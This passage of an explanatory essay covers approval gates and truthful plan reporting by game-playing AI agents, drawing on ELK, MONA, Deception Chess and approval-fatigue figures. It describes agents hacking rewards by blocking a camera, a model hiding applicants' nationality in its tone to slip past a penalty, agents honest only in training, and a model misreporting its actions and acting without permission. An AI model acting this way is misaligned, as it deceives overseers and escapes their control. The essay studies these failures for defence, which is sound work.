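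The organiser managed to run only one more game, with the opposite result. The player was new to chess, and the advisers were much stronger than those in the first game. With time running out, one of the liars urged the player to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the player took the rook at once, lost the queen in return and was soon checkmated. We can't attribute the loss to deception alone, because the player also had trouble with chess notation and hadn't realised that there were two liars. But a person who has to approve an agent's plans may well be short of time and unsure of the notation too.

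More explanation doesn't help much if the person can't check it. In both games the advisers explained their moves as well as they could. The second player could follow lines only a move or two deep, so the discussion turned to general principles, and the honest adviser struggled to show that his principles applied better than the liars' did.

### Explanations that win approval

People will probably approve a request more often if the agent gives a reason for it. That doesn't mean they decide better, because a convincing reason also gets bad plans approved.

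We can use the earlier example to calculate how much this matters. Suppose that without explanations a person approves 80% of good moves and 30% of bad ones. Asking then yields 7 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.3 = 3.8. With explanations, the person approves 95% of good moves and 60% of bad ones, and asking yields 7 × 0.95 − 6 × 0.6 = 3.05. The person approves more moves and probably feels better informed, but the results are worse. These percentages are invented, and a designer would have to measure the real ones for each agent and kind of explanation.

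Studies of explanations don't always produce the figures needed here. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment that taught people two chess tactics, forks and pins, through puzzles with recommended moves. Participants received either no explanations, "placebic" ones that sound like reasons but contain nothing useful, or ones they could act on. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. They then tested the participants on new puzzles.

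The placebic group is valuable because it separates the effect of information from the effect of merely being given a reason. The Frogger study had no such group. But the recommended moves were always the best ones, so nobody had a wrong recommendation to refuse. To find out whether explanations lead people to accept bad plans, a researcher would have to include some, explain them as fluently as the good ones and count how many people approve them.

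People trusted the Frogger explanations, and a language model missed more violations after reading another model's reasoning. These results give some reason to worry that an agent's reasons could lead people to approve bad plans, but neither study measured how often people approve bad plans in a game. Until a study does, a designer could reduce the risk by showing the plan first, recording the person's answer, then showing the agent's reasons and asking again. Comparing the two answers would show how much the reasons persuade people, and including plans known to be bad would show whether the reasons persuade people to approve those plans.

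### Adding a second adviser

A person who can't check an explanation might still be able to follow an argument between two experts. In *Advisor games*, Christiano proposed a game with a friendly adviser, who wants the person to do well, and an adversarial adviser, who wants them to do badly. Each recommends a decision. The person can question both but doesn't know which is which, and has to pick one of the recommendations.

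Christiano meant this as a definition of understanding. If a person understands why a decision is good, they should be able to tell it from a bad one by examining the explanations, without trying either. A vision program's output would be understandable if the program could convince a blind person that its output was correct, even with an opponent arguing against it. A method passes the test if the person gets good results whatever the adversarial adviser does.

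In the two-key game, one adviser might recommend the red key because it is closer, and the other could point out that taking it would lock out a second player. If only the first adviser spoke, the person would have to think of this objection themselves.

Christiano admits that the proposal has a flaw. Suppose the person already knows a reliable program for the task, and the friendly adviser always recommends whatever that program outputs. If the two advisers disagree about the output, the person can ask them for the first step where their calculations differ, then check only that step. This always exposes the liar, but it only verifies that the recommendation is the program's output. The person learns nothing about why the decision is good and still has to trust the program. Christiano considered several rules that might exclude this trick and found none of them very satisfactory.

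We also learn little from a test in which the honest adviser is the better speaker, because a person who always believes the more eloquent adviser will be misled when the liar is more eloquent. The two *Deception Chess* games were close to advisor games, but with an extra liar. In the second, the honest adviser was right about the decisive move but failed to convince the person.

Christiano also described a version for decisions that come up too often for a person to make. A simple program, the arbiter, first lets the two advisers try to settle their disagreement and calls the person only if they can't. It also tracks which adviser has given bad advice and learns to ignore that adviser. This would give an approval gate another trigger, with the agent asking for approval when a second system, trained to look for objections, finds one that the agent can't answer. The person would see fewer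 requests, and each would come with the strongest objection to it. But if both systems missed the same problem, they would agree too readily and the person would not be called.

### How often people say yes

Detailed figures on approvals come from programming rather than games. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default with an automatic check for most individual users and teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason that users approved 97% of the requests. Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving.

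A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect judge would approve 97% of all the commands. A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. According to a blog summary of Anthropic's results by Hyrax, a software vendor, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic check caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

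A judge who catches 13.6% of bad moves approves the other 86.4%. In the earlier example, asking this person would yield 7 − 6 × 0.864, or about 1.8, even if they never refused a good move. A perfect judge would yield 7, and not asking yields 1. This comparison is rough because shell commands aren't chess moves and the company that published the results was also promoting the automatic check. Still, the decline over a session is a reason to worry about any plan to send a player 45 requests in one game of Dota 2.

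According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with about 3% of individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests. That is plausible, but people may also reject a plan because they have changed their mind or want a different approach, so the rejections don't show that they would notice a dangerous step. The difference does suggest that a person's answer has more influence on a plan than on a single command, which favours asking about subgoals or whole plans in a game.

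Experienced users seem to move away from approving steps in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with its agents. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the study, this share rises to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, and the rate of interruptions rises from 5% to about 9%. These users may be watching the agent and stopping it when something looks wrong. In a game, this works for mistakes that the person can stop in time, but it is too late to interrupt if the agent has already used the red key and nobody can use it again.

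Who is asked also matters. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), a program suggested moves and messages to people playing Diplomacy. Novices accepted its advice more readily than veterans did, and both groups accepted moves more readily than messages. The novices may have been sensible to do so, since the program's moves were probably better than their own. But the people least able to spot a bad plan may also be the most likely to approve it.

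A designer can test whether the person can judge plans by mixing known bad ones into the real requests and blocking the agent from carrying them out. In the two-key game, a bad plan might be a route that traps the player. If the person approves most of the bad plans, the approval step needs fewer requests, more time for each, or a better judge. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study improved at AlphaZero's concepts only after studying examples, so practicing with the agent's plans before the game might also help.

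### Keeping to what the person approved

The off-switch game assumes that once the person agrees, the robot does the action "as promised". A designer can't take this for granted, as Cicero's replanning showed.

An approval gate therefore needs to stay active after the person answers. In the two-key game, a separate program could store the approved plan and block the "pick up" action whenever the agent faces the wrong key. If the blue key now looked quicker, the agent would have to ask for new approval before switching to it. In chess, the program would compare each move with the approved line.

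Such a simple check wouldn't work in Dota 2. Heroes going to attack the top tower may take the same path as heroes going to ambush an opponent, and it may be impossible to tell them apart until the fight begins. The program could block attacks on any building other than the approved one, but it would need more rules to cover everything else that "attack the top tower" leaves unspecified.

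## Training an agent to report its plans truthfully

A lock can stop an agent from departing from its approved plan, but by then the person may already have approved a false announcement. An obvious way to get truthful announcements is to reward the agent for making them.

Gato, which DeepMind presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), is a single network that can play Atari games, chat, caption images and control a robot arm. Because it can both play and talk, the forum post *A rough idea for solving ELK* proposes asking it what it is going to do next and training it until its answers are honest. Gato learned by predicting actions and text in recorded data, so the proposal would add training by reward.

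### One round with the crystals

The agent collects crystals in a field of red, yellow and green ones. The post begins with a failure, in which the agent says it will pick up all the green crystals and then picks up every crystal. To train the agent out of this, the author proposes the following round:

1. The agent looks at the field and announces its plan.
2. A person who knows which colours pay in this round answers yes or no. The answer is no if the plan would lose points.
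3. After a yes, the agent plays. When it ends the round, it gains points for the right crystals and loses points for the wrong ones.

In the post's example, only yellow crystals earn a reward at first. The agent announces that it will pick up all colours, and the person says no. The rules then change so that every colour earns a reward. The agent announces the same plan, and this time the person says yes. It collects everything and gets its reward, which the author says reinforces honest behaviour.

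The reward does strengthen a true statement here, but it would strengthen a false one just as much. Suppose there are three crystals of each colour, each worth one point gained or lost, and a refused plan earns nothing:

| What the agent says | What it would collect | Points if only yellow pays | Points if every colour pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All colours" | Everything | 0 (refused) | 9 |
| "Yellow" | Yellow | 3 | 3 |
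| "Yellow" | Everything | −3 | 9 |
| "Green" | Everything | 0 (refused) | 9 |

The last row shows the lie described at the start of the post. When every colour earns points, the person approves "green" because green crystals earn points, and the agent then gets nine points for taking everything, the same score it would get for telling the truth. Training strengthens whatever the agent said and did before a good result. An agent that could see which colours earn points would do equally well by always saying "yellow" and then taking whatever was worth taking.

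The author wants to speed up the training by adding a language model that reads the agent's announcement and works out whether the plan would earn a reward. This saves the person's time, but the language model, like the person, judges only the announced plan and not whether the agent follows it.

### Rewarding a match between words and moves

The designer can close this gap by comparing the announcement with the crystals the agent takes and deducting a point for each difference. An agent that says "green" and takes everything then loses six of its nine points, while one that says "all colours" keeps all nine.

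An agent can also avoid the penalty by being vague, since "I will pick up some crystals" is true in nearly every round. The post's author expects the agent to learn how much detail to give, so that in a maze it would describe its turns as well as the colours. That would happen only if people refused vague plans, or if the reward were higher for more specific announcements.

The agent may also change its plan to suit its announcement. Suppose an agent does best by adapting to another player. It then collects 9 crystals on average, but its moves match its announcement only 70% of the time. With a fixed plan, "green, then yellow", it collects 7 and its moves always match. If a match earns a bonus of b points, the adaptive plan scores 9 + 0.7b on average and the fixed plan scores 7 + b, so the fixed plan scores higher when b is above about 6.7.

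This isn't necessarily bad for approval. A person can hold an agent to "green, then yellow", and may be glad to give up two crystals for that. But a rising match rate can come from simpler plans as well as from more accurate announcements. To match its announcement, an agent might also keep walking towards a key that has become unreachable, unless the comparison lets it announce a change of plan first.

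### Honest only during training

A reader of the post asked in a reply what would happen if the agent learned about deception, noticed that it was probably in training, and appeared honest for that reason. The author took this to mean an agent that tells the truth in simulation and lies in the real world, called it "definitely a bad scenario", and conceded that the method doesn't prevent it.

An agent's honesty can fail later even if the agent has no concept of deception. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite Langosco and colleagues' "move right" agent, which was rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level and learned to move right instead of seeking the coin. A crystal collector could similarly learn to say whatever its trainers approve of, which in training might always be the truth.

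The author suggests discouraging lies by training the agent to use as little computation as possible, on the theory that lying takes more computation than honesty. That seems plausible for an agent that has to work out the truth, invent something else and keep track of both, but some false answers take less computation than true ones.

### The truth, or what a person would believe

The post's title refers to a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and people choose actions whose forecasts look good. But some actions would replace the diamond with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts would look good too. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must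 represent the trick somewhere in its hidden state, and the problem is how to extract that information.

The natural approach is to add a second output to the network, the reporter, which answers questions such as "is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly when they can't tell. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

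The difference is easier to see with crystals. Suppose a camera awards the points, and pays for anything that looks yellow. Some of the red crystals have a coat of yellow paint, which reflects light slightly differently. Two agents have both learned to register the difference and both collect painted crystals, because the camera pays for them. The people in charge want only real yellow crystals, so they ask each agent what it is about to collect:

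| Crystals it will collect | Can the person tell? | The translator's answer | The simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yellow | Yes | "Three yellow" | "Three yellow" |
| Two yellow, one red with peeling paint | Yes | "Two yellow and a painted red one" | "Two yellow and a painted red one" |
| Two yellow, one red with perfect paint | No | "Two yellow and a painted red one" | "Three yellow" |

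If training includes only situations like those in the top two rows, both agents give the same answers and get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the translator. If a perfectly painted crystal ends up in the training data and the person labels it yellow, the simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistake. The people in the chess experiments misjudged both moves and advisers, so a designer should expect some labels to be wrong.

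The simulator may also need less computation. It can describe what the picture looks like to a person, while the translator has to find the sign of paint in its hidden state and put it into words. Training for efficiency could therefore favour the simulator over the translator. Christiano and colleagues discuss several ways to make training favour honest answers when both reporters score the same, and argue that these are insufficient too.

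They look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails. They don't claim that training would usually produce a simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter the training would find. A designer who needs only a fairly reliable game agent could accept a method that they reject.

### What a game designer can check

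A game has an advantage over the vault because the program that runs it has a complete record of what happened, including which crystals have paint on them, even if nobody can see it on the screen. The designer can take the correct answers from this record instead of asking a person, so the simulator loses points for every painted crystal it calls yellow.

Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea for the vault. A trusted person operates the machinery, tries to fool the other people watching and then writes the correct answers. In their example, the camera has a hundred software faults that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer would be wrong, so the training favours the translator.

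But the training could also produce a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer who checks all hundred faults. This reporter would catch every trick the operator could think of and get a perfect score, but would still miss a trick that relied on something no person knows, such as an unfamiliar property of transistors.

They then suppose that other AI systems teach people enough science to understand such tricks. This might take far more computation than training the predictor did, since a network can learn to make good predictions that nobody can explain. People could also try to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. AlphaZero's concepts pose a mild version of this problem, since nobody had names for them but the grandmasters could still learn to use some of them.

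A designer can check some of a game agent's answers against the game's record, which shows which crystals the agent took, in what order, and what was under the paint. The designer can train the agent on questions about all of these facts and have reason to trust its answers in similar games. The record doesn't show why the agent chose a plan, or whether the plan will cause harm that the game doesn't count. On those questions, the agent may still score best by reporting what a person would believe.

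Christiano and colleagues deliberately limited themselves to plain facts about the world, leaving out what an AI is trying to do. The honest reporter they want would tell a person that a crystal has paint on it, but the person would still have to decide what the agent's interest in painted crystals meant.

### Rewarding the step instead of the result

Now suppose the agent can paint crystals itself. It could paint a red one yellow, pick it up and collect the points. Ordinary training would reinforce the painting because it leads to points later. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

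Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for schemes of more than one step. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Unlike ordinary training, MONA counts only the reward for the current step, which has two parts:

r = r(now) + r(approval)

The first term is the game's reward for this step. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects, made without seeing what happens afterwards. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero in the formula for the return and replacing later rewards with the overseer's estimate. The agent then gets no reward for painting a crystal unless the overseer thinks painting crystals is a good idea. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

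Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. One is a grid game with a hole, two boxes and a camera, where the agent should push only one box into the hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. The game ends when the camera sees a box go in, so an agent can score more by blocking the camera's view and putting both boxes in. For example, a 10-step intended solution would score 0.90, while blocking the camera and taking 25 steps would score 1.75. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed this difference using the original researchers' released data, reporting a reward hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and zero under MONA.

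In another task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which the researchers scored with those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

The remaining task is the closest to having an agent explain itself. A language model first rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data used for this task, an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time.

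The ordinary model hardly ever triggered a penalty, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the application. The MONA model's performance did not fall sharply, and its score was about the best possible without using nationality.

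A person reading those rewritten applications would have found nothing false in them. A game agent might learn to do the same if it were rewarded for announcing a plan and then playing well, using details of the announcement as notes to itself that nobody else can read. MONA removes the incentive to leave such notes, because the later moves no longer affect the reward for writing the announcement.

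### What MONA doesn't make honest

MONA rewards an agent for steps that the overseer expects to be good, so the agent may describe those steps falsely if that earns more approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for instance by making a person think the step will turn out well. They also note that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer judges it would make reward hacking within a single step more likely, and an approval gate requires the agent to give such an explanation.

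Painted crystals already lying in the field pose the same kind of problem, because the agent needs only one step to pick one up, and an overseer who can't see the paint will approve. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't help with this kind of reward hacking and recommend combining it with other methods. They advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. This advice is also sensible for deciding how much of a game each request should cover, which in the two-key game is probably one key.

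The overseer's approval has to depend on whether a step looks good beforehand, not on how the game turns out when it is played to the end. In the loan task, the researchers tried to improve the overseer's estimates by having a frozen copy of the model finish each case, and the hacking came back, with nationality again hidden in the tone. Playing a line out is harmless in chess because the rules define winning exactly, but it is risky where the score can be wrong, as in the camera and paint examples.

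### Training models to admit and to explain

With a language model, a designer can also train the reporting directly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then confess them. When the models were later given hidden objectives in sabotage tasks and questioned, they were more likely to confess the details than before the training, even when their instructions pressured them to conceal the objectives. This is useful because factual errors are easier to check than hidden objectives.

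In a game, this would mean asking the agent whether it intends anything it hasn't announced. The training might make a truthful answer more likely, but a person can't treat "no" as proof. Questioning the agent after the game would be too late to save the red key, though the designer may learn what to look for next time.

A confession can also be false. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, added a small set of extra weights to a language model to make it describe behaviour it had picked up in later training, such as giving harmful advice on one topic. Their method detected all seven hidden behaviours they had planted. An earlier method missed some and consistently reported behaviours that weren't there. The new method still produced false reports, at roughly half the rate, so a designer would have to check each report against what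 the model does.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, describe a way to get correct answers to questions about what caused a model's output. In one set-up, they delete part of the model's input, such as a line reading "Hint: B", run the model again and record whether its answer changes. They then train an explainer, usually a copy of the same model, to predict from the original input whether the answer will change.

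In the two-key game, a designer could delete the remark that good players prefer blue, run the agent again and note which key it takes. After thousands of such runs, an explainer could learn to answer "would you have chosen blue without that remark?" That question is close to "why that key?", for which the designer previously had no correct answers. The method covers only the influences that somebody thinks of deleting, and it can mislead when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If the blue key is also nearer, the agent may still take it when the designer only deletes the remark or only moves the key.

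Li, Guo and colleagues also trained explainers to describe what individual features of Llama's hidden state respond to. Another language model judged the descriptions on a scale from 0 to 100. A trained copy of Llama scored 76, and Qwen, a model from a different family, scored 70 after the same training. An untrained copy of Llama scored 40, and a simple program that looked up the most similar feature in the training data scored 59. The gap between the trained copy of Llama and Qwen was wider on whole hidden states, which none of the explainers had seen in training. The researchers measured how well each description predicted when the state would be active, and the copy of Llama scored 50, compared with 21 for Qwen.

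They take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But two models closely related to the Llama model scored 49 and 47 on the same test, so the result may depend on the explainer's resemblance to the model it explains, as it seemed to for the verbalisers.

The model under study stays fixed, and only the copy learns to explain. This suits a game agent, because training the copy can't make the player weaker. But since the copy gives the explanations, they may go out of date if the player is trained further.

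A model can also become less honest about its actions from one version to the next. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on why OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would go ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both counts. An approval gate needs an agent to report its actions honestly and to ask for permission, so a designer should test for both again after every round of training.

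### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI warned in 2025 that penalising a language model for unwanted reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Rewarding a game-playing model for honest-looking reasoning, as well as for an honest announcement, could have the same effect.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. One rule, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that the programs that score a model's work during training should not see its step-by-step reasoning. This makes the reasoning more likely to remain useful to a monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out.

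Developers have found such a rule hard to follow. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for repeatedly letting reasoning text influence training. Redwood points out that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an accident, and that later models could inherit the habit if their training starts from such text. OpenAI made the same kind of mistake in some of its training runs and found no clear damage. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. A small amount of accidental grading may therefore do little harm, but this is weak evidence about the effects of grading the reasoning on purpose in every game.

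In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality, and still passed it on through its tone. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to discuss nationality before this training. If so, keeping graders away from the text would not have prevented the concealment.

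A crystal-collecting agent that writes should probably produce its reasoning and its announcement as separate texts. No grader sees the reasoning, and it doesn't affect the reward. A program compares the announcement with the agent's later moves, and the result has to affect the reward, or nothing would train the announcement to be accurate. The reasoning can then serve as an independent check. If the reasoning includes "take the painted one, they won't notice" and the announcement is "three yellow", the designer has found something that the comparison with the moves would miss. The separation may be imperfect, since one network writes both texts and training on the announcement could also change how it reasons.

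After such a discovery, it is safer for the designer to fix the cause, in this case a camera that gives points for paint, and train the agent again. Deducting points for what the check found would turn the check into a grader.

### What readable plans cost

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will achieve less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. Their example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Go player Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each step in advance wouldn't have rewarded the move, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it. The move was good because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Where the reward can be wrong, the overseer can't tell whether an equally baffling move is a discovery or a trick. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present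 systems, because those systems can do only limited harm.

Some of the points MONA lost were for behavior that should not have been rewarded. In the loan task, it lost only the points that came from using nationality. In the programming task, it lost points from trivial tests but wrote better programs. A designer who looked only at the training reward would have judged MONA the worse method in both tasks.

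Performance can drop severely when the overseer is a trained network instead of a perfect one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an agent with perfect approval pushed the single box into the hole as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best of the learned overseers, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs, and the low figure seems to reflect too little learning rather than new cheating, so longer training might raise it. Designers still need to report how often an agent succeeds as well as how often it cheats, because an agent that stands still also never cheats.

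In Sokoban, by contrast, Chung and colleagues trained the explicit planners' models on the whole image, which made the planners easier to predict without making them play worse.

Reading an agent's plan takes extra computation, even if the agent doesn't change. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' internal activity, reasoning and actions adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That system looks for dangerous behaviour in far larger models, so the percentage may be quite different for a tool that reads a game agent's plans.

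A designer can measure the cost in playing strength by training two agents that differ only in whether they earn a bonus for accurate announcements, and letting them play each other. If the agent with the bonus scores a share s of the points, the difference in rating on the scale used in chess is

400 × log₁₀(s ÷ (1 − s))

If the agent that announces its plans scored 45%, it would be about 35 points weaker, a difference most people playing alongside it would hardly notice. At 25%, it would be about 190 points weaker. The designer could then try a smaller bonus, or ask for less detail in the announcements, and see how much strength returns.
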